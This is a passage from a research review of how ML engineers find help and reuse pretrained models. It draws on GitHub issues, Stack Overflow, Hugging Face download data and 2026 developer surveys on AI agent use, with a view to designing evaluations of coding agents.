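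Stack Overflow is less suitable for questions about a particular repository because few of its users know the code, so Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied issue trackers instead in *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* They collected 24,953 issues from 576 GitHub repositories, each holding the official code for a paper from one of ten leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2022. Annotators sorted a random sample of 384 issues into 13 categories by the main reason for raising them.

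| Reason for the issue | Share |
|---|---|
| Runtime error | 23.2% |
| Unclear instructions | 19.5% |
| Abnormal behaviour, such as very slow training | 13.0% |
| Extending the model to new data or uses | 10.9% |
| Details of the implementation | 9.1% |
| Missing dataset, model or code | 7.3% |
| Seven other categories | 16.9% |

A sample of 384 issues has a margin of error of up to five percentage points, so runtime errors may not outnumber unclear instructions overall. In 19 of the issues, people could not find a dataset or trained model they needed. These are among the few posts that directly show a need for artifacts, although issues on Hugging Face are more informative about the reuse of models.

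Repository owners or users had closed 67.5% of the issues, half of them within four days. The mean time to close was 47 days because some issues stayed open for a year or more. The person who raised the issue closed it in 40% of cases, often after a discussion led to a solution. In 11.8% of all issues, nobody else showed interest.

Academic groups owned 513 of the 576 repositories, so many of the people asking were presumably researchers trying to reproduce a result. An ML engineer who adapts published code to a product will run into the same missing files and runtime errors, but may care less about whether the code matches the paper.

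People also seem to take different problems to the two sites. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (Mojica-Hanke, Bayona and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2020 comparison by Han and colleagues of posts about TensorFlow, PyTorch and Theano. On Stack Overflow, discussion of TensorFlow and PyTorch centred on preliminary preparation, especially errors, while on GitHub it centred on preparing data and training models.

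### Two problems in issue threads

Islam and colleagues reproduce an issue from scikit-learn's tracker, titled "SVC() and SVC(probability=True) give inconsistent predictions". `SVC` is a classifier that finds a boundary between classes, and `probability=True` makes it also estimate how likely each label is. If an engineer trains it on the same customer messages with and without the option, she expects the same labels with probabilities added, but some of the labels change.

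Her code raises no error, so she has no message to search for. The documentation covers hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting the settings that the programmer chooses before training, but she has no reason to suspect tuning. The obvious explanation is a bug in the library, which is what the user who filed the real issue concluded. One of the library's developers replied that the problem was with tuning. An engineer who searches for the two function calls could find this thread and learn where to look. An agent without web access would have to find the problem by experiment, for example by changing the settings and checking whether the labels still disagree.

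The other problem is a version conflict. Asgari and colleagues describe an issue in RagFlow, a framework for building AI systems that retrieve documents. An upgrade removed a class that the code for agents' tools relied on, so the agents failed when they ran. An engineer could work out from the error message and the installed files that the class is missing, but not whether the maintainers removed it on purpose or which older version still worked. The project's issue tracker is probably the first place anyone would explain this.

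The answer to a common version conflict may spread to other sites. Apache Spark 2.0 changed how programmers process a table in its ML library, MLlib, which broke code written for earlier versions. The fix is to add one word, `rdd`, so that the code calls `spark_df.rdd.map`. The question about this became one of the most upvoted on MLlib. But an engineer who meets a conflict soon after an upgrade may have only the issue thread to consult.

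### Language model libraries and agent frameworks

Newer studies cover people who build software around language models, which is part of ML engineering as defined here but often doesn't involve training a model. Many of these developers ask their questions on forums run by model providers, which a study of Stack Overflow alone would miss. *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (2024) covers 26,474 questions from OpenAI's developer forum as well as posts from Stack Overflow. *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (2024) uses a sample of 2,364 posts from the OpenAI forum, which its researchers sorted by hand into 26 subcategories.

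Asgari and colleagues collected Stack Overflow posts about AI agents, and about a fifth of them were about installation and dependency conflicts, the largest of the seven topics. These questions were among the easiest to resolve, while the hardest were about retrieving documents for a model to use and coordinating the steps of an agent's work. People asked about the harder topics less often, waited longer for answers, and more often got no accepted answer.

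The researchers describe their final collection as 3,191 questions with accepted answers, but that total appears to count questions and answers as separate posts, since before the last filter they had 2,871 questions and only 530 accepted answers. If so, only about 18% of the questions had an accepted answer, compared with 39% for ML tags in the older study. Developers of AI agents may therefore find solutions on Stack Overflow less often than other ML developers did a decade ago.

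The same team ran a topic model on 64,098 issues from 18 GitHub repositories for building or running agents. Installation and dependency problems made up 5.9% of the issues, breakages in the LangChain framework another 5.9%, and faults that appeared after an update 3.9%. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) analysed 8,710 GitHub discussions from 1,575 projects and found version problems in more than 23% of the projects. The first study's percentages are shares of issues and the second's is a share of projects, so they are not comparable. Both studies suggest that library changes routinely cause problems for agent developers.

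### What people do not post

Developers post questions only about needs that other sources did not meet. Berman chose forum questions for this reason, following the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who argued that people notice infrastructure when it breaks down. This suits a study of breakdowns, but most uses of online resources don't involve one. For example, hardly any of the Flex programmers who searched for a reminder would have needed to post a question.

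Post counts also distort the relative size of the needs that do appear. A common error and a rare one may each produce a single question, even if thousands of people read the answer to the common one. Alshangiti and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues both use view counts as a partial remedy, although a view doesn't show that the page helped. Islam and colleagues set a minimum score, which has a similar effect because it removes questions that few people cared about, including some of the hardest.

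Posts seldom mention artifacts either, because people have little reason to post when a download succeeds. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Machine Learning Asset Management* draws on 15,065 posts from several platforms about problems such as tracking model versions and data origins, but these also come from people who had run into trouble.

Evaluators can use posts mined from Stack Overflow and GitHub to find problems where an agent may need other people's experience, mainly setup, library changes, and data that differs from the tutorial's.

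### The fall in posting

Stack Overflow is also losing the questions these studies depend on. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports that people asked 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. That is about 98% below the early 2014 level of more than 200,000 a month.

Techzine's main explanation is that programmers now ask AI assistants inside their editors. It also cites complaints about hostile moderators and a policy of keeping a limited number of "high-quality" questions, which discourages newcomers. The fall in the number of questions alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Researchers could try to separate the causes by comparing Stack Overflow with a similar site whose users had little access to AI assistants, or by comparing topics the assistants handle well with topics they handle badly.

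Stack Overflow says the number of questions is not a good measure. The count omits people who read old answers, and an archive with few new posts can still help with old problems, though it will be less useful for new ones. An engineer or agent searching for an error from a library released in 2025 will probably find fewer Stack Overflow answers than someone who searched for a TensorFlow error in 2017, and may depend more on the library's issue tracker.

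Recent posts will also be an unusual sample. If many people ask an AI assistant first, the questions that still reach Stack Overflow will come disproportionately from people whom the assistant failed or who avoid such tools. The share of questions about a difficult topic could then grow simply because assistants are answering the easy ones.

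## Reuse of pretrained models and packages

Public code and download records are better evidence of how often ML engineers use files made by others than Stack Overflow questions and GitHub issues, which give little idea of it. A program that loads a pretrained model usually contains the model's name, and Hugging Face counts downloads from its hub. Researchers have analysed both and have also interviewed people who reuse models at work.

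### How an engineer picks a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who had each published between 4 and 2,500 models on Hugging Face. Eight were engineers, three were technical leads and one was a data scientist, and seven of the 12 worked for small organisations. These interviewees are much closer to ML engineers as defined here than the people in the search logs are. But the researchers recruited from Hugging Face's most prolific contributors, so the sample excludes engineers who download models but never publish any.

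The interviewees described similar workflows, which the researchers summarised in four stages: deciding whether to reuse a model, selecting one, evaluating it on the task, and deploying it.

The engineer with the customer messages would start by writing down the model's required inputs and outputs, how fast and small it has to be, and which licence terms her company can accept. She would then decide whether to reuse a model. Three of the 12 interviewees reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.

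Next she searches the hub, which sorts models by domain and task. Most interviewees treated popularity as a sign that other people trusted a model, and one said "lots of downloads" made a model a good starting point. They also commonly chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed those companies had cleaned the training data carefully. The engineer reads each candidate's model card, a page where the publisher can describe the model's training data, performance and intended use. She checks the licence and whether the model will fit in her GPU's memory.

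Loading the model takes about one line of code, such as a call to `from_pretrained` with the model's name. She then fine-tunes the model on her labelled messages and tests it on messages she held back. Interviewees often did this with several models and compared the results. If none works well enough, she goes back to the hub, or even reconsiders whether a pretrained model suits the task. She may also have to go back when she tries to deploy the model, for example if it is too large for the company's servers. The researchers concluded that engineers repeat these steps more often with models than with ordinary software packages, because they can't easily judge a model before trying it on their own data.

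Three of the interviewees said they fine-tuned models every day. For engineers like them, downloading weights is routine, and choosing between models is part of the job. A sandbox that supplies one suitable model can still test whether an agent can fine-tune, but it leaves out the search for a model and most of the comparison between candidates.

### Missing and misleading model cards

Ten of the 12 interviewees complained that the hub lacked details about models, and nine had found that a model performed differently than its publisher claimed. Two said they sometimes could not reproduce a publisher's result after following the same steps with the same model and data, and even the same hardware.

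Many models on Hugging Face have no model card. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus et al., 2024) found cards for 52% of the 239,422 models on the hub in June 2023. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) later found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. But the median card had only about 238 words, and cards tended to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text as people fine-tuned models that were already fine-tuned. The increase may therefore have given engineers little new information.

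Licences are often missing too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models in which 32% specified a licence and 14% disclosed their training data. Documentation is better for the models people download most. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators describe 2,875 heavily downloaded models, and about 31% of 2025 downloads in this group went to models without a documented licence. An engineer who uses popular models will therefore meet fewer gaps than the hub-wide average suggests, but still some. In 2022, the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face had 6.9 million downloads a month and no model card.

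The licence on a model card may also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues traced how models were derived from one another, in families as large as that of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Licences tended to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes in ways that departed from the original model's terms. An engineer who adapts a derived model for a commercial product should therefore check the base model's licence as well. An agent evaluated only on accuracy has no reason to do so, even if its sandbox gives it access to every card.

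### Problems after the download

Taraghi and colleagues studied what goes wrong when people reuse models. They collected 11,175 discussions from the Hugging Face forum, dating from July 2020 to June 2023, read 455 of them closely, and sorted the 737 problems they recorded into 17 categories.

| Subject of the problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Using and understanding a model | 14.4% |
| Training, including fine-tuning | 11.9% |
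| Memory and performance | 10.9% |
| Platforms and libraries outside Hugging Face | 9.1% |
| Tutorials and documentation | 8.1% |
| A complete solution for a specific task | 7.6% |
| Finding and using datasets | 6.9% |
| Output the user could not explain | 6.9% |
| Nine other categories | 24.2% |

Most of these problems arise after someone has found a model, and access to the hub alone would not solve them. Many of the memory problems came from handling large weight files or running a model on several GPUs. An agent will run into them only if the evaluator gives it a large enough model or several GPUs.

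The forum is a less reliable source of answers than Stack Overflow by the usual measure, the share of questions with an accepted answer. Only 9% of the forum's discussions had one, compared with 39% of questions under ML tags in Alshangiti and colleagues' older study. But forum users may be less likely to mark an answer. In the sample, the share rose from 11% to 16% when it included discussions where someone wrote that a reply had worked.

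The researchers looked for root causes in these 72 resolved discussions. In 32% the user didn't know Hugging Face's libraries or their functions well enough, and in 26% they lacked programming skill or theoretical knowledge. Missing documentation caused another 12.5%. These figures probably overstate how often users' lack of knowledge is the cause, because they exclude unresolved discussions, and a missing fact is easier to supply in a reply than a fix for an obscure fault.

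The forum also has about seven times as many discussions under "Beginners" as under "Intermediate", the label that probably fits working ML engineers better. Intermediate users seemed to ask more about converting models and understanding how they work, and less about complete solutions. But the percentages for this group are all multiples of about 2.6%, which suggests they come from only about 38 problems, so one or two more posts could change the ranking.

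### Projects that load pretrained models

Code shows reuse more directly than forum posts do, because a program names the model it loads even when loading causes no trouble. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2024) used these names in *PeaTMOSS* to build a dataset that links GitHub projects to the models they load.

They read the documentation of 27 Python libraries that download models from Hugging Face or from PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection, and listed 474 signatures, each pairing a library import with a call that loads a model. They then searched public GitHub repositories for these signatures. A text search also finds commented-out code, so they analysed the structure of each program to confirm that it made the call. This left 28,575 repositories as of July 2023.

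Finally, they extracted the model names from the calls, which was possible for 15,129 repositories (53%). These loaded 2,530 different models, and each repository linked to about three models on average. In the rest, the name may come from a settings file or from the user when the program runs, so analyzing the code alone can't reveal it. The repositories that used Hugging Face mostly loaded language models (75%), whereas 96% of those that used PyTorch Hub loaded models for images.

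The count of 28,575 is a minimum, because the search engine covered only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and the researchers fully analysed only the most popular libraries. It is also a poor guide to how many serious products use pretrained models. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) starts from the same dataset and keeps only projects with at least 100 stars, of which 3,067 load models from Hugging Face and 1,707 from PyTorch Hub. At least 83% of the original projects therefore had fewer than 100 stars. Some of the remaining projects only host tutorials, so the paper uses manual review to find working applications.

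*Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (2025) also draws on a subset of PeaTMOSS. Half of its projects are at least three years old and have 29 or more contributors, which makes them more like professional software. But both works start from repositories that existed in mid-2023, so they can't show how many projects load models now.

PeaTMOSS also saved copies of 14,296 models, most of them from Hugging Face, and found that the originals of 2,321, about one in six, were no longer available by November 2023. An engineer who returns to a project after a few months may find that her code still names a model that no longer exists. An evaluation task that downloads models from the live hub could become impossible for the same reason, which a frozen mirror would prevent.

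### A few models get most of the downloads

The hub now holds more than two million models, but engineers use only a small part of it. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, obtained its weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. They took the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks. Many models reappeared from week to week, so this gave only 2,875 different models, which received 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's report attributes the same 49.6% to the top 200 models, which seems to be a misreading of this result.

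More recent figures also show that downloads are highly concentrated. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analysed the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of this group's downloads, and the top 100 had 53.4%. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads.

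#### Automated downloads

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a download, because many downloads come from programs that fetch the same model repeatedly. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

Longpre and colleagues limited the effect of repeated downloads by counting one download per user per day. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion downloads for 3,000 models, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for nearly the whole hub over five years. Growth since 2025 may explain part of the gap, but repeated downloads probably explain much of it. They may also explain why downloads look much more concentrated in the AI Wire's figure than in Longpre and colleagues' data, where it took 851,000 models, 45% of the hub at the time, to cover 97.6% of downloads.

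Counting each user once a day still includes downloads by automated tests that run every morning. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's release, reasoning that better or cheaper models usually appear by then. This removes many automatic downloads of old models, but also downloads by engineers who deliberately choose an older model. For example, it would exclude an engineer who follows Hugging Face's current guide to fine-tune DistilBERT, which came out in 2019.

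*Learning From the Best* (2026) examines what popular models have in common. Its results are almost the same when it leaves out the 1% of models with the most downloads, so a few extreme cases did not produce the findings. However, automated downloads may also inflate the counts of the remaining 66,239 models.

Coding agents will make the counts harder to interpret. Hugging Face now publishes monthly data on agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which it calls real users of its hub. When an engineer asks an agent to fine-tune a classifier, the agent may choose the model, and its choice is included in the totals engineers use to judge which models others trust.

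#### Size and age

An evaluator could decide which models to copy into a sandbox by looking at where downloads are concentrated. Most of these models are small enough to copy. The median downloaded model had 406 million parameters in 2025, which take up less than a gigabyte at two bytes each. The mean had risen to 20.8 billion parameters because some people download very large models.

However, engineers who want the newest model for a task would not find it in a collection chosen by total downloads. The AI Wire reports that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, yet Hugging Face finds that interest in a model tends to peak right after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

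Some popular models, such as Meta's Llama models, are also gated, which means that users must accept conditions or share information before they can download them. Gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' annotated group in 2025. An agent without an approved account could not download them even with unrestricted internet access.

### Packages and their versions

Engineers need packages to use a model. In PeaTMOSS, five libraries, including Transformers, accounted for 96% of the repositories with code that loads Hugging Face models.

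One install command usually fetches far more packages than it names. Each package declares the other packages it needs and the versions it accepts. Python's installer, pip, looks for a set of versions that satisfies all these declarations and downloads it. If no such set exists, installation fails. Even when installation succeeds, the engineer may get a version her code was not written for.

The renamed argument in Transformers shows how this happens. A script with the new name fails on older versions of the library, and a script with the old name fails once the maintainers have removed that name. If a repository asks for `transformers` without a version number, someone who installs its dependencies later gets the newest release and may see an error the original programmer never saw. If the repository specifies a version, the script should keep working as long as that version remains compatible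 with the user's Python, GPU software and other packages.

Model weights don't change in this way. One interviewee in the 2023 study mentioned a large language model that had problems during training, which its developers had not retrained because of its size. Partly for this reason, some interviewees cared less about how actively a publisher maintained a model than programmers usually care about the maintenance of packages. Engineers thus often use fixed weights with software that changes.

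Several interviewees wanted publishers to supply an environment image, a ready-made copy of the software used to train a model, so they would not have to work out the right versions themselves. An evaluator who preinstalls packages in the sandbox gives the agent something similar.

Researchers can measure a failure rate by installing the declared dependencies of a sample of public repositories or notebooks and running the code. Posts and interviews can't show how often installation fails. This rate would be an upper estimate of how often engineers give up, since an engineer can try another version, read the error message or search the issue tracker.

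### Copying code from notebooks and repositories

Model hubs seem to have replaced some copying of code. All 12 interviewees preferred to get models from a hub, even when they had found the design in a research paper. One described Hugging Face models as "plug and play", whereas using a model from GitHub often meant working through someone else's scripts first.

Engineers still need code to prepare their data and train the model, and they can get it from tutorials. Of the problems that Taraghi and colleagues recorded, 4.6% involved Hugging Face's official tutorials, examples and notebooks. In one discussion, a user who had followed the translation tutorial with their own dataset got an error and asked whether the dataset's format was the cause. The user had copied working code and changed only the dataset, as the engineer does when she replaces film reviews with customer messages.

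The repository studies largely leave out code copied from tutorials. *Software Dependencies 2.0* separates projects that only demonstrate a model from working applications, and *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* plans to exclude popular educational projects. That makes sense for research on how developers maintain software, but engineers may copy from tutorials more than from finished applications. Copied code also has no import statement or other link to its source, so a method like PeaTMOSS's could not detect it.

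Some copying is visible on Kaggle, a site that runs ML competitions, because competitors can publish notebooks for others to copy. Starting from a public notebook and improving it is normal there. But the notebook may contain a nearly complete solution to the exact competition problem, which an engineer working with private company data would rarely find. Copying on Kaggle is therefore good evidence that people reuse code for cleaning data or training a common type of model, and weaker evidence that engineers at work can find whole solutions.

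### Reuse inside companies

Public records are a poor measure of work inside companies. PeaTMOSS contains only public repositories, and an engineer's classifier for customer complaints would normally stay in a private one. Some companies also run internal registries where staff get approved packages and models. If a company downloads DistilBERT once and a hundred engineers copy it from the internal server, Hugging Face records a single download. An automated test that fetches the same model every day for a year could add 365 downloads, even by Longpre and colleagues' stricter count.

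Many engineers also use closed models, which they can't download and instead reach through a company's servers. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which these models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. When an engineer sorts customer messages with a closed model, the hub has no record of it. Unlike the engineer using DistilBERT, she also needs network access each time her program runs.

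Privacy concerns can keep companies from using hosted models. One interviewee saw it as a reason against Hugging Face's hosted service that they could not send a sensitive dataset to its servers. Companies in this position have to download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

Other reports on open models tend to use the same records, so they don't fill these gaps. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, relies mainly on Hugging Face's public data on downloads and on which models people have used as a base for others. Even if it agrees with Longpre and colleagues about which models are popular, that is only weak evidence that engineers inside companies choose the same ones.

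## Surveys of where developers say they find answers

Download records and public code reveal little about work inside companies, but researchers can survey the people who work there. Stack Overflow surveys developers every year and published its latest results on 6 October 2026. It collected 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries between 23 June and 5 August, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews (2026).

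Stack Overflow asked what people use when they first tackle a technical problem, and how they had learned a new coding skill or language. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology news site, gives these answers:

| First tackling a technical problem | Share | Learning a skill or language | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online search | 83% | Technical documentation | 58.9% |
| AI agents | 70% | AI code generation tools | 52.7% |
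| Maintained repositories | 44% | Other online resources | 51.7% |
| A trusted person | 29% | Stack Overflow | 33.8% |

The percentages for the four answers about technical problems add up to 226%, so people typically chose more than one. If the same people answered for every option, at least 53% chose both search and AI agents. The answers therefore show which sources people use early, but not which they try first. An engineer who gets an error about `evaluation_strategy` might search for it and ask an agent about it within the same minute.

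Search and AI also overlap, because search engines now often show an AI-written answer above their results and many agents search the web themselves. Some of the 83% may have read an AI answer, and some of the 70% probably relied on web pages their agent found.

The learning figures seem to cover only the 52% of respondents who had learned something new. These respondents named documentation more often than AI tools, but only by about six percentage points. Of the four sources they named, documentation for known libraries is probably the easiest to copy into a sandbox. A trusted person, whom 29% of respondents consult about technical problems, would be much harder to supply.

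### Few developers learn from AI alone

In February 2026, Stack Overflow asked almost 900 of its users how they learn, in one of the short "pulse" surveys it runs between its annual ones. It designed the questions with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 64% used AI to learn, but only 1% used AI alone. 58% used both AI and technical documentation, 54% used AI and other online resources such as search and forums, and 50% used AI and Stack Overflow.

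The company concludes that developers use the older sources to check what AI tells them. That is plausible, but the percentages only show that people used both. Someone might instead read the documentation first and then ask an assistant to explain a confusing paragraph.

These percentages also can't describe the same population as those in the annual survey. Half of the February respondents combined AI with Stack Overflow, yet only 33.8% in the annual survey named Stack Overflow as a source for learning. The February figures may cover only people who use AI, or that smaller survey may have attracted a larger share of the site's regular visitors.

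An agent with no web access and no saved documentation is in much the same position as the 1% of developers who use AI alone, because it has only what its model learned in training and what it can find in the installed files.

In the February survey, 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers started with AI, compared with 29% of experienced developers. Another 30% of experienced developers started with documentation, and the sample is too small to tell which of the two they prefer. Early-career developers were the most likely to use AI at work every day, at 68%, compared with 56% of experienced developers.

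Stack Overflow also found a drop in the number of learning resources people use, but a change in the list of answer choices probably explains much of it. About 49% of respondents used eight or more resources in 2024, 9% did in 2025, and 7% did in February 2026. Developers are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in one year. The company had to adjust the 2024 answer choices to match the later ones, and the number of resources also fell among people who didn't use AI.

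### How many developers use agents

Two 2026 surveys show how much estimates of agent use can depend on who runs the survey. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, reports that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. @IT's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) covers a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July, and gives a figure of 68% for daily use in its headline.

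| Use of AI agents at work | Stack Overflow, April 2026 | JetBrains, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 37% | 68% |
| At least weekly | 50% | 90% |

The mix of occupations doesn't explain the gap, because only 51% of full-stack developers in the Stack Overflow survey used agents at least weekly. The companies may have meant different things by "agent". Stack Overflow had a separate answer for AI technology that is "not autonomous", while JetBrains counted agents on a developer's own computer or in the cloud. But different definitions can't fully explain the gap, because 21% of Stack Overflow's full-stack developers used no AI-assisted technology at all. That leaves at most 79% who used any AI, compared with the 90% who used agents every week in the JetBrains survey.

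Rapid growth may account for some of the difference. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 18% in January to 39% in the summer. But Stack Overflow's annual survey ran partly at the same time as the JetBrains survey, and 65.9% of those who answered its question on AI tools used coding assistants or agents. The most likely remaining explanation is that the two companies reach different developers.

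JetBrains also asked developers how much of their work they do with agents. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that more than half of employed developers who use coding agents had completed over 60% of their development tasks in the past month with an agent's help. @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) applies the same result to all employed developers, which would make agent use somewhat more common. An agent's help could mean anything from answering one question to writing the whole program.

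If most ML engineers now work with agents, evaluators may want to know what those engineers give their agents. JetBrains found that developers with more experience were more likely to supply project context, written guidelines, specifications and ways to verify the result. An agent that gets only a short task description in an evaluation may lack this help, even if it has the same network access as an engineer.

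### Trust and checking

Developers use AI far more than they trust it. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 46% of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. In the 2026 survey, almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and only 6.6% said they trust it with important decisions. The 2026 answers describe trust under particular conditions, so we cannot tell from them whether trust rose or fell after 2025.

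People who use AI more often also trust it more. In the 2025 survey, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily use may have taught people which answers to believe, or people who already trusted AI may have used it more often.

In 2026, 78.7% of respondents said seeing sources was important or very important when judging code or technical answers from AI. An agent without web access can cite the installed files and any saved documents, but it can't check whether a web address it remembers still works. An evaluator who blocks the web therefore can't fully test whether an agent gives engineers sources they can follow.

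In a JetBrains survey reported by IT之家, 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing code and other output from AI, 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it, and 38% struggled to get the results they expected. Yet 76% of those who regularly use AI said they code faster, and 59% said they learn new technologies faster. An experiment by the research organisation METR found that developers can misjudge their own speed, so these answers are weak evidence of time saved.

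Developers don't always check AI output, even when they distrust it. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so its figures need independent confirmation. But respondents have little reason to exaggerate how often they skip a check, and the true share who always check may be below 48%.

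Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% told JetBrains that AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. An AI solution of a given quality is more likely to be better than a beginner's code than an experienced developer's, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that beginners are too easily impressed.

### Data scientists and ML engineers

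The published summaries rarely report ML engineers separately. Stack Overflow broke down its April results by five job titles: full-stack developer, academic researcher, senior executive, software architect and student. Daily agent use ranged from 28% among academic researchers to 52% among architects. Some of the academic researchers may train models, but the category covers every field.

Stack Overflow's survey first let respondents describe themselves as data scientists or machine learning experts in 2015, according to *Stack Overflow Survey*, a page on the OECD's AI website. Stack Overflow also publishes each person's answers without identifying information. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) used these records to calculate AI use among professional developers alone, and a researcher could do the same for ML engineers in any year the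 questionnaire lists their job. JetBrains has also released raw answers from the 2025 edition of its survey.

The ML group might be small, since many respondents skip questions and others would have to be excluded because of their job. Anyone doing this calculation should therefore publish the number of ML engineers behind each percentage.

Kaggle's annual user surveys, which ran from 2017 to 2022, covered a population much closer to ML engineers, though many respondents were students. The surveys ended before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they can serve as a baseline for how people learned and which tools they used before AI assistants became common, but they don't show current practice.

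The answers about technical problems in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey don't show how often ML engineers download models or datasets, because the answer "maintained repositories" could mean code, packages or a model's page on Hugging Face.

### Who answers and what the questions measure

These surveys rely on volunteers. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and describes its respondents as "self-selecting and weighted toward already-engaged users". Developers who stopped visiting the site after switching to an AI assistant are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may understate reliance on AI. The 33.8% who named Stack Overflow as a way to learn is probably too high for developers in general.

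JetBrains may instead overstate the use of agents, if people who follow a maker of programming tools adopt new tools early. It weights its responses to reduce such distortions, and in 2025 it also multiplied the share of responses from an over-represented group by 0.9. It acknowledged that it still could not rule out unexpected fluctuations (JetBrains, 2025). Weighting can correct for a group's size, but not for differences in enthusiasm between members who answer and those who don't.

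The surveys even differ on which programming language is most widely used. In the JetBrains survey, 65% of developers used Python and 59% used JavaScript. In Stack Overflow's survey, 62% used JavaScript and 58% used Python, according to Pplware's *Quais são as linguagens de programação mais usadas em 2026?* (2026). Since most ML engineers write Python, the JetBrains sample may contain more of them, or it may just contain more users of JetBrains' Python editor.

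The number of people who answered a question can also be much smaller than the survey's total. Of the 30,903 people in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 17,464 answered the question on AI use and 14,099 the one on languages. The questionnaire had 103 questions, so people who kept going may differ from those who gave up. @IT's article does not give the number of people who answered the question on technical problems, which produced the 83% and 70%.

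#### Changes in wording

Through 2025, Stack Overflow asked survey respondents whether they used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it instead asked them to tick the kinds of AI tools or agents they used in their "role at work". It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts those who create code as a primary part of their job.

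These changes make it hard to measure growth in AI use. The widely quoted 84% for 2025 included people who only planned to use AI. The answers published by Stack Overflow (2025) put the share who already used it at 78.5%. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% ticked the answer for no AI tools in 2026, which leaves 82.8%. Adoption seems to have grown by about four points, but someone who used AI only for hobby projects could count as a user in 2025 and not in 2026.

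#### What "use" leaves out

When a survey asks whether people use AI, someone who asked an assistant one question last month and someone who delegates most of her coding can give the same answer. Asking how often they use it only partly separates them, because daily users also differ in how much time they spend with the tools. Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that 31% of daily AI users spend at least four hours a day with them.

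Time is also a poor measure of reliance. An engineer may spend hours reading an agent's output and reject it all, or need one line from an assistant to finish her work. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, asks some questions in more detail, including how many AI models people use at work and how far they have changed the default behaviour of their main tool, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely" (*Survey Questions*, 2025). A similar scale for each source would be more useful to evaluators, especially if the question was whether people could have finished their last task without documentation, search or an assistant.

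### Comparing answers with records

Few records from 2026 can confirm the survey answers. The web search logs that researchers have analysed end in 2020, so they can't show whether 83% of developers still start with a search. But they show that developers often searched for error messages before AI assistants arrived, which makes the survey result believable.

Stack Overflow is one of the few sources with both survey answers and records of activity. People now post far fewer questions there, yet a third of survey respondents asked about learning in 2026 still named the site. Both results can be true if people mostly read old answers. Stack Overflow (2025) found that developers were most interested in reading or voting on comments and in reaching a question through a search engine, while answering questions ranked sixth. These are stated preferences, but they fit the fall in posting.

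Sergeyuk and colleagues found that JetBrains's logs and survey answers about switching between windows match less closely. If JetBrains gave the same survey to the developers who share their logs, it could learn whether developers misjudge their own habits.

Some companies now publish figures on agent use from their own systems. Libnanews describes a technical note from August 2026 in which Uber attributes more than 70% of its code change requests to agents. This is in line with the heavy use reported to JetBrains, but a request may change a single line or add a whole feature. Uber still requires engineers to approve or take over some of the work, so the figure measures how often agents submit changes and is weak evidence of how much of the work they do without help.

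## Experiments that give or withhold a source of information

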